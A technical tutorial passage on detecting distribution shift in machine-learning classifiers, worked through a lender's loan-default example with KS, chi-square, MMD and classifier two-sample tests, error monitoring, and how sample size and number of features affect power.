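# Detecting distribution shift by comparing data or by monitoring a classifier's error

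## What is distribution shift, and what can be checked before and after training?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into classes. It is trained on one set of data, the training data, and then used on another, the deployment data, usually on the assumption that both follow the same statistical pattern. Distribution shift occurs when they don't, and it can make a classifier perform worse even if its code has no faults. One way to detect it is to compare the two sets of data directly, which can be done before any classifier is trained. The other is to compare a trained classifier's error on new cases with the error its developers had reason to expect.

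Suppose a lender wants to predict which borrowers will default. For each past loan, it has the application (income, debts, earlier missed payments and so on) and the outcome (repaid or defaulted). It trains a classifier on these loans and runs it on every new application. The lender learns the outcome of a new loan only months later.

Suppose the classifier uses only whether the applicant missed a payment on another debt in the past year. In an invented sample of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 had missed a payment, and 120 of them defaulted. Of the other 800, 80 defaulted. The most accurate rule predicts default for everyone who missed a payment and repayment for everyone else. It is wrong about the 80 borrowers who missed a payment but repaid and the 80 who hadn't missed one but defaulted, so its error is 160 in 1,000, or 16%.

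### The joint distribution and how it can change

Let X stand for the inputs (the application) and Y for the label (repaid or defaulted). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. In the example it consists of four probabilities: 12% of borrowers missed a payment and defaulted, 8% missed one and repaid, 8% had a clean record and defaulted, and 72% had a clean record and repaid. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in deployment.

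A joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets side by side:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the default rate among applicants of a given kind. P(X|Y) is the mix of applicants within a class. Here, 60% of the defaulters had missed a payment, compared with 10% of those who repaid. The joint distribution can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y), and each named type of shift is a change in one factor of a product while the other stays the same.

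Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Say the lender signs up a new broker, whose clients raise the share of applicants with a missed payment from 20% to 30%. People with a missed payment still default 60% of the time, and people without one 10% of the time. Defaults rise to 25% of loans and the rule's error rises to 19%, but no other rule based only on whether someone has missed a payment would do better.

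In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, a recession raises the default rate from 20% to 40%, while the distribution of features among defaulters and among repayers stays the same. The classifier's error rises to 22%.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and labels. For example, mortgage rates jump, and the default rate among people with a clean record rises from 10% to 20%. The classifier's error is now 24%, but comparing applications can't reveal the change because the applications look the same as before.

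These definitions overlap. In the recession, P(Y|X) also changes, because the default rate among applicants with a missed payment rises from 60% to 80%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the types by causal direction. They use the term "covariate shift" only where the inputs determine the class. For example, they think a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use "label shift" only where the class determines the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms. Loan default doesn't fit neatly into either category, because heavy debts help to cause a default, but a household's money trouble can cause both the earlier missed payment and the later default.

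The broker and the recession both raise the share of applicants with a missed payment to 30%. A lender that has only the new applications cannot tell which has happened, so it does not know whether to expect 25% or 40% of its loans to fail. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift.

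Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, put sizes on the pieces with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. The divergence between the joint distributions splits along either factorisation:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

For the recession, the total change is about 0.105. In the right-hand split, all of it comes from P(Y). In the left-hand split, only 0.028 comes from the applications, and the rest comes from the default rates for a given kind of applicant. Comparing applications alone can therefore pick up little more than a quarter of the change.

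Researchers disagree about how often shifts come in pure form. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues largely set aside simultaneous changes in both factors because they considered them rarer than the pure types and, at that time, impossible to solve. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, hold that P(X) and P(Y|X) change together in many real applications. Neither claim is based on counts, but the later view seems likelier for a lender, since a recession changes both who applies and who defaults. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) also reports criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is insufficient.

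Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y), which *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes as the standard usage. The narrower sense of "concept shift", a change in the relation between inputs and label, is more useful for choosing a detector, because comparing data and monitoring a classifier's error differ most on that kind of change.

### Expected error and statistical tests

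A classifier's expected error is the probability that it misclassifies a new case from a given distribution. For the one-fact rule, this is the total probability of the two combinations in which the rule is wrong, 8% + 8% = 16%. For a real classifier with many inputs, the expected error has to be estimated. The classifier's error on the loans it was trained on is a poor estimate, because training fitted it to those particular loans.

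k-fold cross-validation gets round this with the training data alone. The lender splits its old loans into k equal parts, say five parts of 2,000 loans each. It trains a classifier on four parts, counts the mistakes on the fifth, and repeats the exercise until each part has served once as the test. The average of the five error rates is the cross-validation error, and every loan in it faced a classifier that had not learned from that loan.

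Cross-validation forecasts the classifier's error only for loans from the same distribution as the old ones. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) cites a 2007 warning from Sugiyama and colleagues that cross-validation expectations become unreliable once the distribution changes. This is a problem when choosing between models, but it makes the forecast useful for detecting a shift. If the classifier misjudges new loans much more often than forecast, a shift is a leading explanation, along with bad luck and a faulty forecast.

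Comparing data directly requires a two-sample test, which judges whether two samples came from the same distribution. Even samples from the same distribution differ somewhat, so the test measures the difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. It signals a shift when that probability falls below a limit set in advance, commonly 5%. Lu and colleagues consider calculating this probability indispensable because a measured distance is meaningless for detection without it.

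The limit is also the false alarm rate that the tester accepts. At 5%, about one check in twenty will signal a shift when nothing has changed. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size, and it grows with the size of the change and the number of cases. Suppose the lender knows that 20% of its old applicants had missed a payment, and the true share has risen to 30%. An exact test at the 5% limit detects the rise about one time in three with 50 new applications and nearly always with 500.

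### What each family needs

Distribution-based detection tests whether a reference sample from normal conditions and a new sample come from the same distribution. The lender needs its old applications and a batch of new ones, but usually no outcomes. That is why Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, chose this approach for their own monitoring system. But some tests do need outcomes. Maia Polo and colleagues test separately for changes in P(X,Y), P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), and all but the test on P(X) need labels for the new cases.

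To learn whether its applicants have changed, a lender should use all past applications as the reference sample, including those it rejected. Its training data leave out rejected applicants because it learns outcomes only for the loans it granted. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that the credit-scoring literature studies this gap under the name reject inference. If the lender compares its granted loans with all new applications, a test with enough data will signal a shift even if the applicants have not changed. The difference it detects is real and may well hurt the classifier, but it has been there from the start.

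Performance-based detection tests whether a trained model's error on new labelled cases exceeds its expected error. The lender needs the classifier, an expected error such as the cross-validation error, and a batch of new loans with known outcomes. If the expected error is 16%, the lender should find about 32 mistakes in 200 such loans, and 48 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines the task more strictly. Before deployment, the makers have a calibration sample from normal conditions. A shift counts as harmful only if it degrades performance excessively, and the monitor must keep the probability of a false alarm below a set limit. By this standard, even a large change in the applicants should not raise an alarm if the error stays the same.

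| | Distribution-based detection | Performance-based detection |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A reference sample and a sample of deployment inputs; usually no labels | A trained model, its expected error, and labelled deployment cases |
| When it can first run | As soon as both samples exist, even before training | After training, once outcomes for new cases arrive |
| What an alarm means | The two samples probably come from different distributions; the model may or may not suffer | The model probably makes more mistakes than expected; the cause is still open |

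An alarm from comparing data does not necessarily mean that the classifier's error has risen, which is easy to forget in practice. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detectors watching a model's inputs or predictions rely on the assumption that drift there indicates a possible loss of performance. The assumption holds for the lender's new broker, since the error rose from 16% to 19%. But a broker with unusually careful clients might have cut the share of missed payments from 20% to 10%. The applications would have shifted by the same number of percentage points, and the error would have fallen to 13%.

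"Before" and "after" training refer to the earliest point at which each family of methods can run. Monitoring error requires a trained classifier, but the lender can compare data before training and repeat the comparison every month once the classifier is in use. *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for building reliable machine learning systems, lists divergence in the data and failure of the model as two things to monitor after deployment. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues trained classifiers on the first part of each dataset, then ran detectors from both families on the batches that followed. An early comparison gives the lender the chance to gather newer loans, or drop old ones, before training the classifier.

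Some distribution-based methods can be used only after a classifier has been trained. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical study of shift detection, includes a technique that compares the distribution of a classifier's outputs on old and new inputs. It counts as distribution-based because it is a two-sample comparison and needs no new labels.

When a classifier is launched, there may be no data yet for either comparing distributions or monitoring error. Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* describes introducing a credit score based on mobile-phone transactions in a new market, with no examples of repayment there and no knowledge of how the borrowers' features are distributed.

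Researchers who work on data streams, where cases keep arriving over time, use their own names for the two families of methods. Lu and colleagues call them "data distribution-based" and "error rate-based" drift detection, and find that the latter is the largest category. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) treats "performance-based" and "error rate-based" as synonyms, while *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses "learner-based".

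The labels can mislead because papers apply them differently. The review by Lu and colleagues lists ADWIN, a widely used algorithm that detects changes in a running average, among the error-rate methods. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* classifies it as "distribution monitoring" because it compares recent values with earlier ones, even though those values measure a model's performance. Checking what goes into a detector is safer than relying on its label.

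Both families of methods judge groups of cases. Deciding whether a single application is unusual is a separate problem, called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection. *Failing Loudly* observes that shift detection becomes anomaly detection when the new sample contains only one case, and Lu and colleagues explain that a single case carries too little information about the overall distribution.

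An applicant who reports a yearly income of 40 million is an anomaly, but one such application in an otherwise normal month is not evidence of a shift. Conversely, a batch of 1,000 applications with 300 missed payments can be evidence of a shift even if each application is ordinary, because the number of missed payments is unusual. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore measures detection on single images and on windows of images separately. Larger windows generally improved detection in that paper but took longer to fill.

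## How can two datasets be compared before a model is trained?

Suppose the lender has 500 past applications and 500 new ones and has not trained a classifier yet. Each application has about twenty features, some of them numbers, such as income, and others categories, such as the purpose of the loan. The simplest check compares the two sets one feature at a time, with one test for numbers and another for categories.

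### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for a numerical feature

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares running totals. For any income t, let F_old(t) be the share of past applicants who earn t or less, and F_new(t) the share of new applicants who do. The test statistic D is the widest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|, over all values of t

If 60% of past applicants earn 40,000 or less, compared with 48% of new applicants, and the gap is no wider at any other income, then D, the widest gap, is 0.12. If incomes have not changed, chance produces a gap wider than about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)) only 5% of the time, where n and m are the two sample sizes. With 500 applications in each sample, this critical value is 0.086. D is larger, so the test signals a shift. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.12, is about 0.0015.

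SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a free implementation of the test, returns D, the p-value and the value at which the gap is widest (40,000 here). The test assumes that the cases are independent and the feature is continuous. If many applicants round their income to the nearest thousand, the usual p-value is too high and the test misses more changes.

The KS test can detect a change in a distribution's shape even if the average stays the same. *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample*, a reference page from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example that compares 50 random numbers from one bell curve with 62 from another. Both curves are centred on zero, but one is 1.7 times as wide as the other. The test statistic D is 0.286, so the test detects the difference at the 5% level (critical value 0.259) but not at the 1% level (critical value 0.310). The test's main limitation is that it handles only one variable.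 *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes extending it to several variables as challenging.

### The chi-square test for a categorical feature

Loan purposes have no natural order, so the lender counts them instead. The chi-square test compares the count in each category with the count it would expect if both samples came from the same distribution:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected, over every category in both samples

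Since the samples are equally large, the expected count is half of each category's total.

| Purpose of the loan | Past applications | New applications | Expected in each | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a car | 200 | 170 | 185 | 2.4 |
| Home repairs | 175 | 165 | 170 | 0.3 |
| Repaying other debts | 125 | 165 | 145 | 5.5 |

The contributions add up to 8.2. For two samples and three categories, the reference distribution is chi-square with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of categories), which gives a p-value of about 0.016. The contributions also show where the change occurred, since two thirds of the total comes from people who want to repay other debts. The test assumes that cases are independent and each falls into exactly one category. A common rule of thumb is that expected counts should be at least five, so the lender should merge very rare purposes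 before testing.

### Testing twenty features, and what separate tests miss

A lender that tests twenty independent features at the 5% limit has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests, so a feature now counts as shifted only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The change in income still counts as a shift, with a p-value of 0.0015, but the change in loan purpose, at 0.016, no longer does.

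The correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% however the features are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated. If all twenty features were copies of one another, the true rate would be only 0.25%, and the lender's test would have less power than a 5% rate allows. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, therefore set the limit from the data. They split the reference sample at random 100 times, run the detector on the two parts each time, and use the p-value that only 5% of these runs fall below. The two parts come from the same distribution, so any alarm is false. The computation is needed only once for each reference sample.

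Testing each feature separately cannot detect a change that leaves every feature's own distribution the same, even with a correction for multiple tests. For example, income and debts might have tended to rise together among past applicants but be unrelated among new ones, although the distribution of each is unchanged.

| | Past applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High income, large debts | 40% | 25% |
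| High income, small debts | 10% | 25% |
| Low income, large debts | 10% | 25% |
| Low income, small debts | 40% | 25% |

In both samples, half of the applicants have a high income and half have large debts. But the share with both a low income and large debts, probably the riskiest group, has risen from 10% to 25%. Testing income and debts separately cannot detect this change, even with a million applications.

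In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) build a continuous version of this example. They draw pairs of numbers in which the second follows a cosine curve of the first, plus noise, and then shuffle the second numbers among the pairs. Shuffling keeps the same first and second numbers but removes the dependence between them, so the comparison can include only tests that consider both numbers together.

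If the lender suspects this change, it can compute each applicant's debt-to-income ratio and run a KS test on it. But twenty features form 190 pairs, and a change may involve three or more features. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that running a separate KS test on each feature was among the more accurate simple detection methods on 21 tabular datasets. This is weak evidence about changes in correlation, however, because most of their simulated shifts added noise to features or removed selected cases, which usually changes the distributions of individual features too.

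### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it using functions that give each case a score. For any such function, the lender could subtract the average score of new applicants from that of past applicants. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class of smooth functions can produce.

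Nobody has to search through the functions, because the squared MMD reduces to three averages:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Here k is a kernel, a formula that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. If past and new applicants follow the same distribution, two applicants from different samples are on average as similar as two from the same sample, and the three terms cancel.

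In the example with income and debts, suppose the bandwidth makes the similarity 1 for applicants who match on both features, 0.5 for those who match on one, and 0.25 for those who match on neither. The average similarity is then 0.585 between two past applicants, 0.5625 between two new applicants, and 0.5625 between a past and a new applicant. MMD² is therefore 0.585 + 0.5625 − 2 × 0.5625 = 0.0225, which is above zero even though neither feature's own distribution has changed.

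A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a value at least this large:

1. The lender pools all 1,000 applications and computes MMD² for the true division into past and new.
2. It shuffles the labels "past" and "new" at random and computes MMD² again.
3. It repeats the shuffle B times, say 999.
4. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an MMD² at least as large as the true one)/(B + 1).

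If none of the 999 shuffles of the dataset labels gives a value as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.001. The test assumes that the cases are independent, so that every assignment of labels is equally likely when there is no shift, but it doesn't assume any particular distribution for the features. Schrab and colleagues prove that a permutation threshold keeps the false alarm rate within its limit at any sample size, whereas some earlier MMD tests guaranteed this only for large samples.

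The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle enough data will reveal any difference. Gretton and colleagues contrast this with a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tail weights. The lender should also put its features on a common scale first, because otherwise a difference of a few thousand in income will far outweigh a difference of thirty years in age.

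The bandwidth is harder to choose. Many users set it to the median distance between pairs of cases, but Schrab and colleagues point to experiments in which this rule gave low power because the distributions differed at a much finer or coarser scale. Another option is to choose the bandwidth on part of the data, but this leaves a smaller sample for the test. Schrab and colleagues propose MMDAgg, which runs the test with many bandwidths on the full sample and signals a shift if any of the tests detects one, after correcting for the number of tests. In their experiments, adding bandwidths did not reduce power.

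MMD also yields a "witness function", the smooth function whose average differs most between the two datasets. It is positive where past cases are denser and negative where new cases are denser. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a normal distribution against a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) with the same mean and variance. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher. It can't be plotted this way for data with twenty features, and the distance has no natural unit. MMD also compares every pair of cases, so ten times as much data takes a hundred times as long to process, although faster approximations exist.

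### The classifier two-sample test

In the fourth test, the lender trains a classifier to tell past applications from new ones. If it does better than guessing, the two samples must differ. Practitioners often call this method adversarial validation, and Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt call the model a domain classifier. The domain classifier is separate from the model that will later predict defaults, and it needs no loan outcomes.

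Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe five steps:

1. The lender labels each past application 0 and each new application 1, and pools them.
2. It splits the pool at random into a training half and a test half. In this example each half has 250 past and 250 new applications.
3. It trains a classifier on the training half to predict the label.
4. The classifier predicts the label of every application in the test half, and the lender records the share it gets right.
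5. The lender calculates how likely chance would be to produce an accuracy at least this high.

Suppose the classifier is right about 280 of the 500 held-out applications, or 56%. If the distributions were identical, any classifier's expected accuracy would be 50%, and its number of correct answers would vary like the number of heads in 500 coin tosses. The standard error of the accuracy would be √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The observed accuracy is 6 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, above 50%. Chance would produce a result at least this good about 0.4% of the time, so the lender should conclude that the applications have changed.

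The 50% baseline holds because the test half is balanced. If 80% of its cases were past applications, a classifier could reach 80% accuracy by labelling every case "past". The coin-toss calculation also requires independent cases. If some customers applied several times, their applications could end up in both halves, and the classifier could score well by recognising those customers.

Unlike an MMD value, a classifier accuracy of 56% has a direct interpretation. The share of applications that the classifier labels as new is 12 percentage points higher in the new sample than in the old one, for example 54% compared with 42%. So the evidence for a change is strong, but the samples still overlap heavily.

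A classifier that fails to beat 50% is less informative, because it may only have been a poor choice of classifier. In the example with income and debts, the best rule guesses "past" when income and debts are both high or both low, and "new" otherwise, and is right 65% of the time. A logistic regression that adds separate contributions from income and debts cannot express this rule and will stay at 50%. Models that can combine features, such as random forests (collections of decision trees) or neural networks, are a safer default.

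Flexible models need more training data, but cases used for training can't be used for the test. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) compares this to the trade-off between bias and variance. Under Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 56% has roughly an 85% chance of triggering the alarm with 500 held-out cases, but only about a one-in-three chance with 100. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) identifies a second weakness, which is that accuracy measures only whether each guess was right and ignores how confident it was.

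These losses may be tolerable. Ramdas and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied two bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their means. They were surprised to find that the power of testing through a simple linear classifier's accuracy improves at the best possible rate as the problem gets easier. This is a narrow case, and a test that improves at the best rate could still have a constant disadvantage.

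### Finding where the samples differ

The domain classifier gives each held-out application a probability of being new, so the lender can sort the applications by this probability and read the ones at the top. If 45 of the 50 highest-ranked applications are new and most of them came through one broker, the lender can contact that broker. Applications with probabilities near 50% look alike in both samples and need no attention.

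Feature importance, a measure of how much the classifier relies on each feature, is a second clue to what differs between the samples. One way to get it is to remove a feature, retrain the classifier, and see how far its accuracy falls. If accuracy falls from 56% to 51% without the loan purpose, most of the detected difference involves that feature. In the example with income and debts, removing either feature lowers the best possible accuracy to 50%, because each feature alone looks the same in both samples. This points to a difference in how the two features are combined.

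Some features distinguish the samples for trivial reasons. For example, a date or an application number that rises over time lets the classifier separate past applications from new ones almost perfectly. The lender should leave such fields out of the comparison unless it plans to use them to predict defaults, in which case the near-perfect accuracy is a useful warning.

### How distinguishable are two days of card payments?

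In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) used the classifier approach to measure how much the payments in Belgian shops changed from day to day. Their data covered the 92 days from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a random forest to tell which day a payment came from, using 20,000 payments from each day for training and another 5,000 from each for testing.

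They scored each forest by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When the two classes are the same size and both kinds of error are equally common, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 56% accuracy would score 0.12. The scores formed a 92-by-92 table of distances between days. They did not test each pair for significance because, with 10,000 test payments, even a tiny difference would have been significant, and the sizes of the differences were more useful.

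When Lucas and colleagues grouped similar days with a clustering algorithm, they found four types: working days, Saturdays together with most Fridays, Sundays together with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. The algorithm had no access to a calendar, so the close match between these groups and the calendar is good evidence that the distances reflected real changes in behaviour. A bank that compares a Sunday with an ordinary Tuesday will therefore find a shift every week. To detect other shifts, it has to compare Sundays with earlier Sundays.

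Lucas and colleagues then gave the type of day to a fraud classifier as an extra feature. They trained it on seven days and tested it on seven later days, leaving a week between them because investigators need about that long to confirm frauds. Over five test weeks, the average area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of how well a model picks out rare cases, where higher is better) rose from 0.199 to 0.204. It fell in two of the weeks, and the weekly changes, of up to 0.017 in either direction, were larger than the average gain. The study's method for measuring shift is convincing, but the small gain is weak evidence that knowing about the shift improved fraud detection. The researchers caution that the gain might disappear with better features.

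Comparing two samples requires deciding where one ends and the other begins. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) defines drift more generally, as statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. A lender could then test for drift without choosing a cut-off date, by checking whether an application's date can be predicted from its features. The features that depend most strongly on time are also the natural place to look for the cause of the drift.

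### What a few labels add

The lender could not tell from applications alone whether the new broker or the recession had caused the shift, but the outcomes of some new loans, perhaps from a pilot, can distinguish the two. In DetectShift, the framework by Maia Polo and colleagues, the test on Y|X (outcomes given applications) should find no change if the broker is the cause, and the test on X|Y (applications given outcomes) should find none if the recession is.

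DetectShift uses a domain classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy. When the two training samples are equally large, dividing the probability that a case is new by the probability that it is old estimates how much more common such cases have become. Under the new broker, an applicant with a missed payment has a 60% chance of being from the new sample, so the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The average logarithm of this ratio over held-out new cases estimates the KL divergence for X. A second classifier, which is also given the outcomes, estimates the divergence for X and Y together. Subtracting the divergence for X from this total gives the divergence for Y|X, and subtracting the divergence for Y gives the divergence for X|Y.

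The method can measure only changes towards kinds of cases that occurred in the old data. If the lender never had a self-employed applicant before, the ratio for such applicants is infinite.

DetectShift simulates "no change" differently depending on which distribution it tests. For X, for Y and for the joint distribution, it shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among all held-out cases. For X|Y, it shuffles them separately among defaulters and among repayers, so that a change in the default rate cannot cause an alarm. This is exact only if the outcome has distinct classes. For Y|X, it fits a model of the probability of default, replaces the new outcomes with random draws from that model, and checks whether the real outcomes give a larger divergence than the simulated ones. If the model is poor, the false alarm rate can exceed the chosen limit.

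*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) gives another way to test whether Y|X has changed. It weights the cases in one sample so that their inputs match those in the other, then uses a classifier to separate the samples based on inputs and outcomes together. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, every classifier has a weighted accuracy of 50%. The test depends on accurate weights, so the paper reserves a larger part of the data for estimating them.

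Maia Polo and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for a lender with thousands of new applications but only a few outcomes. The lender first trains a domain classifier on the applications alone, then trains a second classifier on just the first one's output and the outcome. The second classifier has two inputs instead of twenty-one, so it can learn from far fewer labelled loans. The shortcut does not raise the false alarm rate.

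Maia Polo and colleagues applied the framework to credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 people per month and five features. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The distribution of the features moved steadily away from that of the first month. From February 2020, when the three-month labels began to cover the pandemic, changes in the rate of late payment, both overall and among people with the same features, accounted for more of the total shift. The researchers speculate that longer payment terms and lower interest rates were responsible, but did not test this. Because the labels took three months to arrive, a lender could not have run the same analysis in February.

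### What can be done before training

Some shifts come from faults in the data pipeline, the chain of forms and programs that produces the records. Suppose a new web form asks for monthly income, while the old one asked for yearly income. D for income will be close to 1, and the domain classifier will be right almost every time. The lender should convert the new figures and rerun all the tests, because a classifier that can separate the samples by income alone may have made little use of smaller differences in other features.

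If a feature's meaning has changed and the lender can't repair the feature, the lender can drop or re-encode it. For instance, inflation raises incomes without making people richer, so the lender might record each income relative to that year's median. If one sample has a single code for home repairs and the other has three, the lender can merge the three to make the samples comparable.

A shift alone is a poor reason to drop a feature. Under the new broker, any two-sample test with enough data will detect a shift in the record of missed payments, but the rule based on that record is wrong only 19% of the time. Without the feature, the lender can do no better than predict repayment for everyone, which is wrong for the 25% who default.

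Collecting more cases helps most where the old data have few examples. The applications that the domain classifier rates most likely to be new show which kinds of borrowers are missing from the training data. The lender can wait for their outcomes, buy records from a credit bureau, or grant a limited number of such loans to learn from them. If the relation between applications and defaults has changed, the lender needs new outcomes and may have to discard older loans, because training on them would give the classifier the wrong default rates.

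When only the mix of applicants has changed, the lender can weight its existing loans instead. Each past loan gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which is the ratio that DetectShift estimates. For the new broker, past borrowers with a missed payment get a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and those with a clean record get 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. The weighted loans then have the same share of missed payments as the new applications, and the training algorithm pays more attention to the borrowers who have become more common. The lender needs to apply the weights in cross-validation as well, or the expected error will still describe the old mix. For label shift the weights depend on the outcome instead. In the recession, past defaulters would count 0.40/0.20 = 2 times and repayers 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 times.

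Maia Polo and colleagues tried weighting on images of handwritten digits. The training data came from MNIST, a standard collection, and the new data included a growing share of images, up to half, from another collection, USPS. DetectShift found a change in X but no evident change in Y|X, which makes sense because an image shows the same digit in either collection. The researchers therefore weighted the MNIST training images with the ratios they had already estimated. Without using any USPS labels, the weighted classifier predicted the mixed data better than the unweighted one.

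The assumption is riskier for a lender, because the same application can have a different chance of default in a different economy. If the lender treated the recession as only a change in applicants, it would use the weights 1.5 and 0.875, and its weighted data would have a default rate of 25% when the true rate is 40%.

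## How reliable are distribution tests, and how much data do they need?

The lender's Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test signaled a shift because the cumulative distributions of old and new incomes differed by as much as 0.12, with 500 applications in each sample. The same gap would not have been significant with 100 applications in each. At the 5% level, the gap needed to signal a shift, called the critical value, depends only on the two sample sizes.

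| Applications in each sample | Gap needed to signal a shift |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

With 100 applications in each sample, the share of people earning under 40,000 could differ by 18 percentage points without triggering an alarm. With a million in each, a difference of 0.2 points is enough to trigger one. Detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as much data in both samples. If the lender has only 100 old applications, the critical value stays near 0.14 even with a million new ones.

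*Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) calls the trouble with very large samples the "vanishing p-value problem" and concludes that it makes hypothesis testing worthless for many big-data applications. That seems too strong, because the test is still correct about whether the distributions differ. But no two months of a lender's applications are exactly alike, so with a million of them the test nearly always finds a difference, and the lender learns little from the result.

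### Setting a threshold on the size of the change

The usual solution is to measure the size of the change and ignore changes below a chosen threshold. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the p-value with an estimate of the divergence, its confidence interval, and the contribution of each category. As a rough guide, it treats a divergence below 0.01 as negligible, 0.01 to 0.05 as small, 0.05 to 0.10 as moderate, 0.10 to 0.20 as noticeable, and above 0.20 as large.

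These bands don't measure how much harm a change does. The new broker's clients shifted the distribution of applications by a KL divergence of only 0.028, which counts as small, but raised the default rate from 20% to 25%. The lender would do better to choose a tolerance based on its own figures.

Suppose the lender decides to ignore any income gap below 0.05. The true gap usually lies within about one critical value of the observed gap, so an observed gap of 0.12 with 500 applications in each sample suggests a true gap of roughly 0.03 to 0.21. Some of that range is below 0.05, so the lender should collect more data before acting. With 10,000 applications in each sample, the range is 0.10 to 0.14, and the lender can be confident that the change exceeds its tolerance. A gap of 0.002 between two samples of a million would no longer cause an alarm.

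### Why many features make a shift harder to detect

The lender has twenty features, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Running a KS test on each number with a Bonferroni correction reduces power less than one might expect. With 500 images in each sample, the correction raises the critical value from 0.086 to about 0.15.

Tests that compare all features at once, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), have a different problem, which is that they become less likely to detect a difference of a fixed overall size as the number of features grows. Some researchers believed the number of features didn't matter, partly because of how simulations had been set up, according to Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. In one earlier experiment, two bell-shaped distributions differed by the same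 amount in every feature, so each added feature also added evidence of the difference.

Reddi and colleagues argued that a fair comparison keeps the KL divergence constant as the number of features grows. They shifted the mean of one feature by one standard deviation and added more and more unchanged features. The power of MMD fell for every bandwidth they tried.

The arithmetic of distances shows why. With one feature of variance 1, the average squared distance between two cases is 2 if they come from the same sample and 3 if they come from different samples. With 100 features it is 200 and 201, so the shift barely affects how similar two cases look. If the bandwidth follows the median rule and d is the number of features, the true value is approximately

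MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (e × σ² × (d + 2))

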